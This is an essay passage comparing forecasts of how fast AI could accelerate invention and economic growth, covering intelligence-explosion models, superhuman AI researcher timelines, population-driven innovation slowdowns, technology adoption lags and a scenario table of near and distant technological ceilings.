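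The same disagreement appears in growth forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come earlier. An economy doubles in under six years at 13% and in under three at 30%.

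Robots could remove some physical bottlenecks by building laboratories and chip factories and running experiments around the clock. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* considers three feedback loops and estimates how likely each is to sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements. The loops rated more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, since new factories take years to build.

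Some steps will stay slow even with perfect robots. A company can run a thousand drug trials at once, but it cannot finish a five-year trial in six months without finding a reliable early sign of the result. Running more trials in parallel still produces more drugs at the end of the five years, so the delay postpones the first results of a speed-up more than it limits the eventual rate of change.

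### What each forecast assumes about the ceiling

Forethought forecasts that AI could compress about a century of technological progress into a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), its report on the subject, splits research effort into thinking, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

S = C^γ × P^(1 − γ)

It suggests using labour's share of income for γ, which is about 0.6 in the United States. With that value, we can estimate how much AI thinking the forecast requires. If research effort grew by 4% a year to keep up with growing difficulty, it would rise about 50-fold over an ordinary century. Making the same progress in a tenth of the time would require ten times that effort by the end, or 500 times today's level. If physical inputs did not grow, C would have to rise about 30,000-fold.

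That is less absurd than it sounds, because effective compute has been growing about twelvefold a year, and anything growing that fast would rise 30,000-fold in a little over four years. The forecast depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. The formula assumes that it can, with diminishing returns, but if experiments are a weak link in Jones's sense, no amount of thinking would be enough without more laboratories. The forecast also assumes that any limit is at least a century of ordinary progress away. At 2% a year, a century of progress would improve technology about sevenfold.

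The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all expect that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such a system would be so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best ones but no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

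Their main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. The forecast has changed a lot in a short time. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Much of the forecast now depends on one estimate for one company, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up.

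This forecast requires room for improvement only in AI. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 even if technology as a whole were close to its limit, but it would then find little to invent outside AI.

The economist Robin Hanson reaches the opposite conclusion without assuming a limit to progress. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. He thinks population will probably peak in about 30 years because people are having fewer children, and that the economy will then shrink and innovation will "grind to a halt", perhaps for centuries.

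He estimates how much innovation would come first. If a growing economy doubles every D years and a shrinking one halves every H years, everything the shrinking economy ever produces equals what the growing one would produce in

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D) years

The world economy has doubled about every 24 years. If women have 1.48 children on average, population halves every 60 years after its peak, and the innovation after the peak adds up to 43 years' worth at the familiar pace. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives a total of about 73 years' worth. With 1.68 children the total is 92 years' worth, and with 1.05 it is 58.

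The standard growth equation gives a similar result. If research effort shrinks by a steady percentage forever, the total of all future research is finite, so technology levels off even if nature sets no limit. This plateau would look like a natural limit, but more researchers would end it. *Ultimate resource peaking*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, adds that the research workforce is ageing. Lindsey suggests delaying the plateau by finding talented people who now lack opportunities and moving more people to the most productive places.

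Hanson makes an exception if sufficiently cheap AI as capable as people arrives before the decline goes too far, though he thought achieving this would be quite a challenge even with several decades. Progress in 2026 makes this exception look more likely than his main forecast. If it applies, a falling population would matter much less for invention, because companies could build AI systems to do research.

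*End State 2030* is the only one of these forecasts that requires both a nearby ceiling in every field and fast progress towards it. At a basic rate of 2% a year, climbing from 85% to 99% of the ceiling would take 143 years; a tenfold speed-up would cut that to 14. AI is therefore the most plausible way for invention to finish anywhere near 2030, though the essay dismisses it as too late. Once invention finishes, the essay predicts a burst of adoption followed by stability.

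### Invention and adoption

Change would continue after invention ended, because existing technologies take time to spread. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and reached about half only around 1920. Factory owners had to replace buildings designed around a central steam engine before they got the full benefit.

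AI is at an early stage of the same process. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Even if AI stopped improving now, firms would spend years learning to use the AI that already exists. Opposition can slow them further. Local protests led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

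Adoption has even further to go across countries. Average income in the world is less than a third of that in the United States, after adjusting for prices. If invention ended in 2030 and the world average then grew by 2% a year through adoption alone, it would take more than 50 years to reach the American level. Education, infrastructure and government also explain part of the gap, but billions of people's lives would still change greatly without any new inventions.

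Adoption could also be explosive. Trammell and Korinek find in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. If such machines doubled in number every two years, there would be about 1,000 times as many after 20 years, all of the same design. Forethought calls this kind of rapid expansion an *industrial explosion*. Energy, land and materials would eventually limit it, but a ceiling on invention would not. The stability that *End State 2030* predicts would then come only after the economy had grown enormously.

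The reverse is possible too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help AI improve itself, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could advance very fast in software and mathematics while most industries change slowly. People outside those fields might then hardly notice the acceleration, even if it astonished those working in them.

The table combines the two uncertainties. It assumes a pace of 2% a year without AI, at which one doubling would take 35 years and ten would take 350. A near ceiling is one doubling away, and a distant one is ten doublings away. A weak speed-up is the 1.8-fold gain from making half the work ten times faster, and a strong one makes all the work ten times faster. For simplicity, the times ignore the slowdown just below the ceiling.

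| | Weak AI speed-up | Strong AI speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Near ceiling | Invention continues for about 19 years, only somewhat faster than before. Adoption has time to keep up, and change fades gradually. | Invention is over in about 3.5 years. Most of the change in people's lives comes afterwards, as they adopt what AI has found. |
| Distant ceiling | Invention continues for about 190 years. The ceiling makes no practical difference to anyone alive today. | Technology improves about 1,000-fold in 35 years. Adoption lags far behind invention, and slow steps such as building and testing set the pace of everyday change. |
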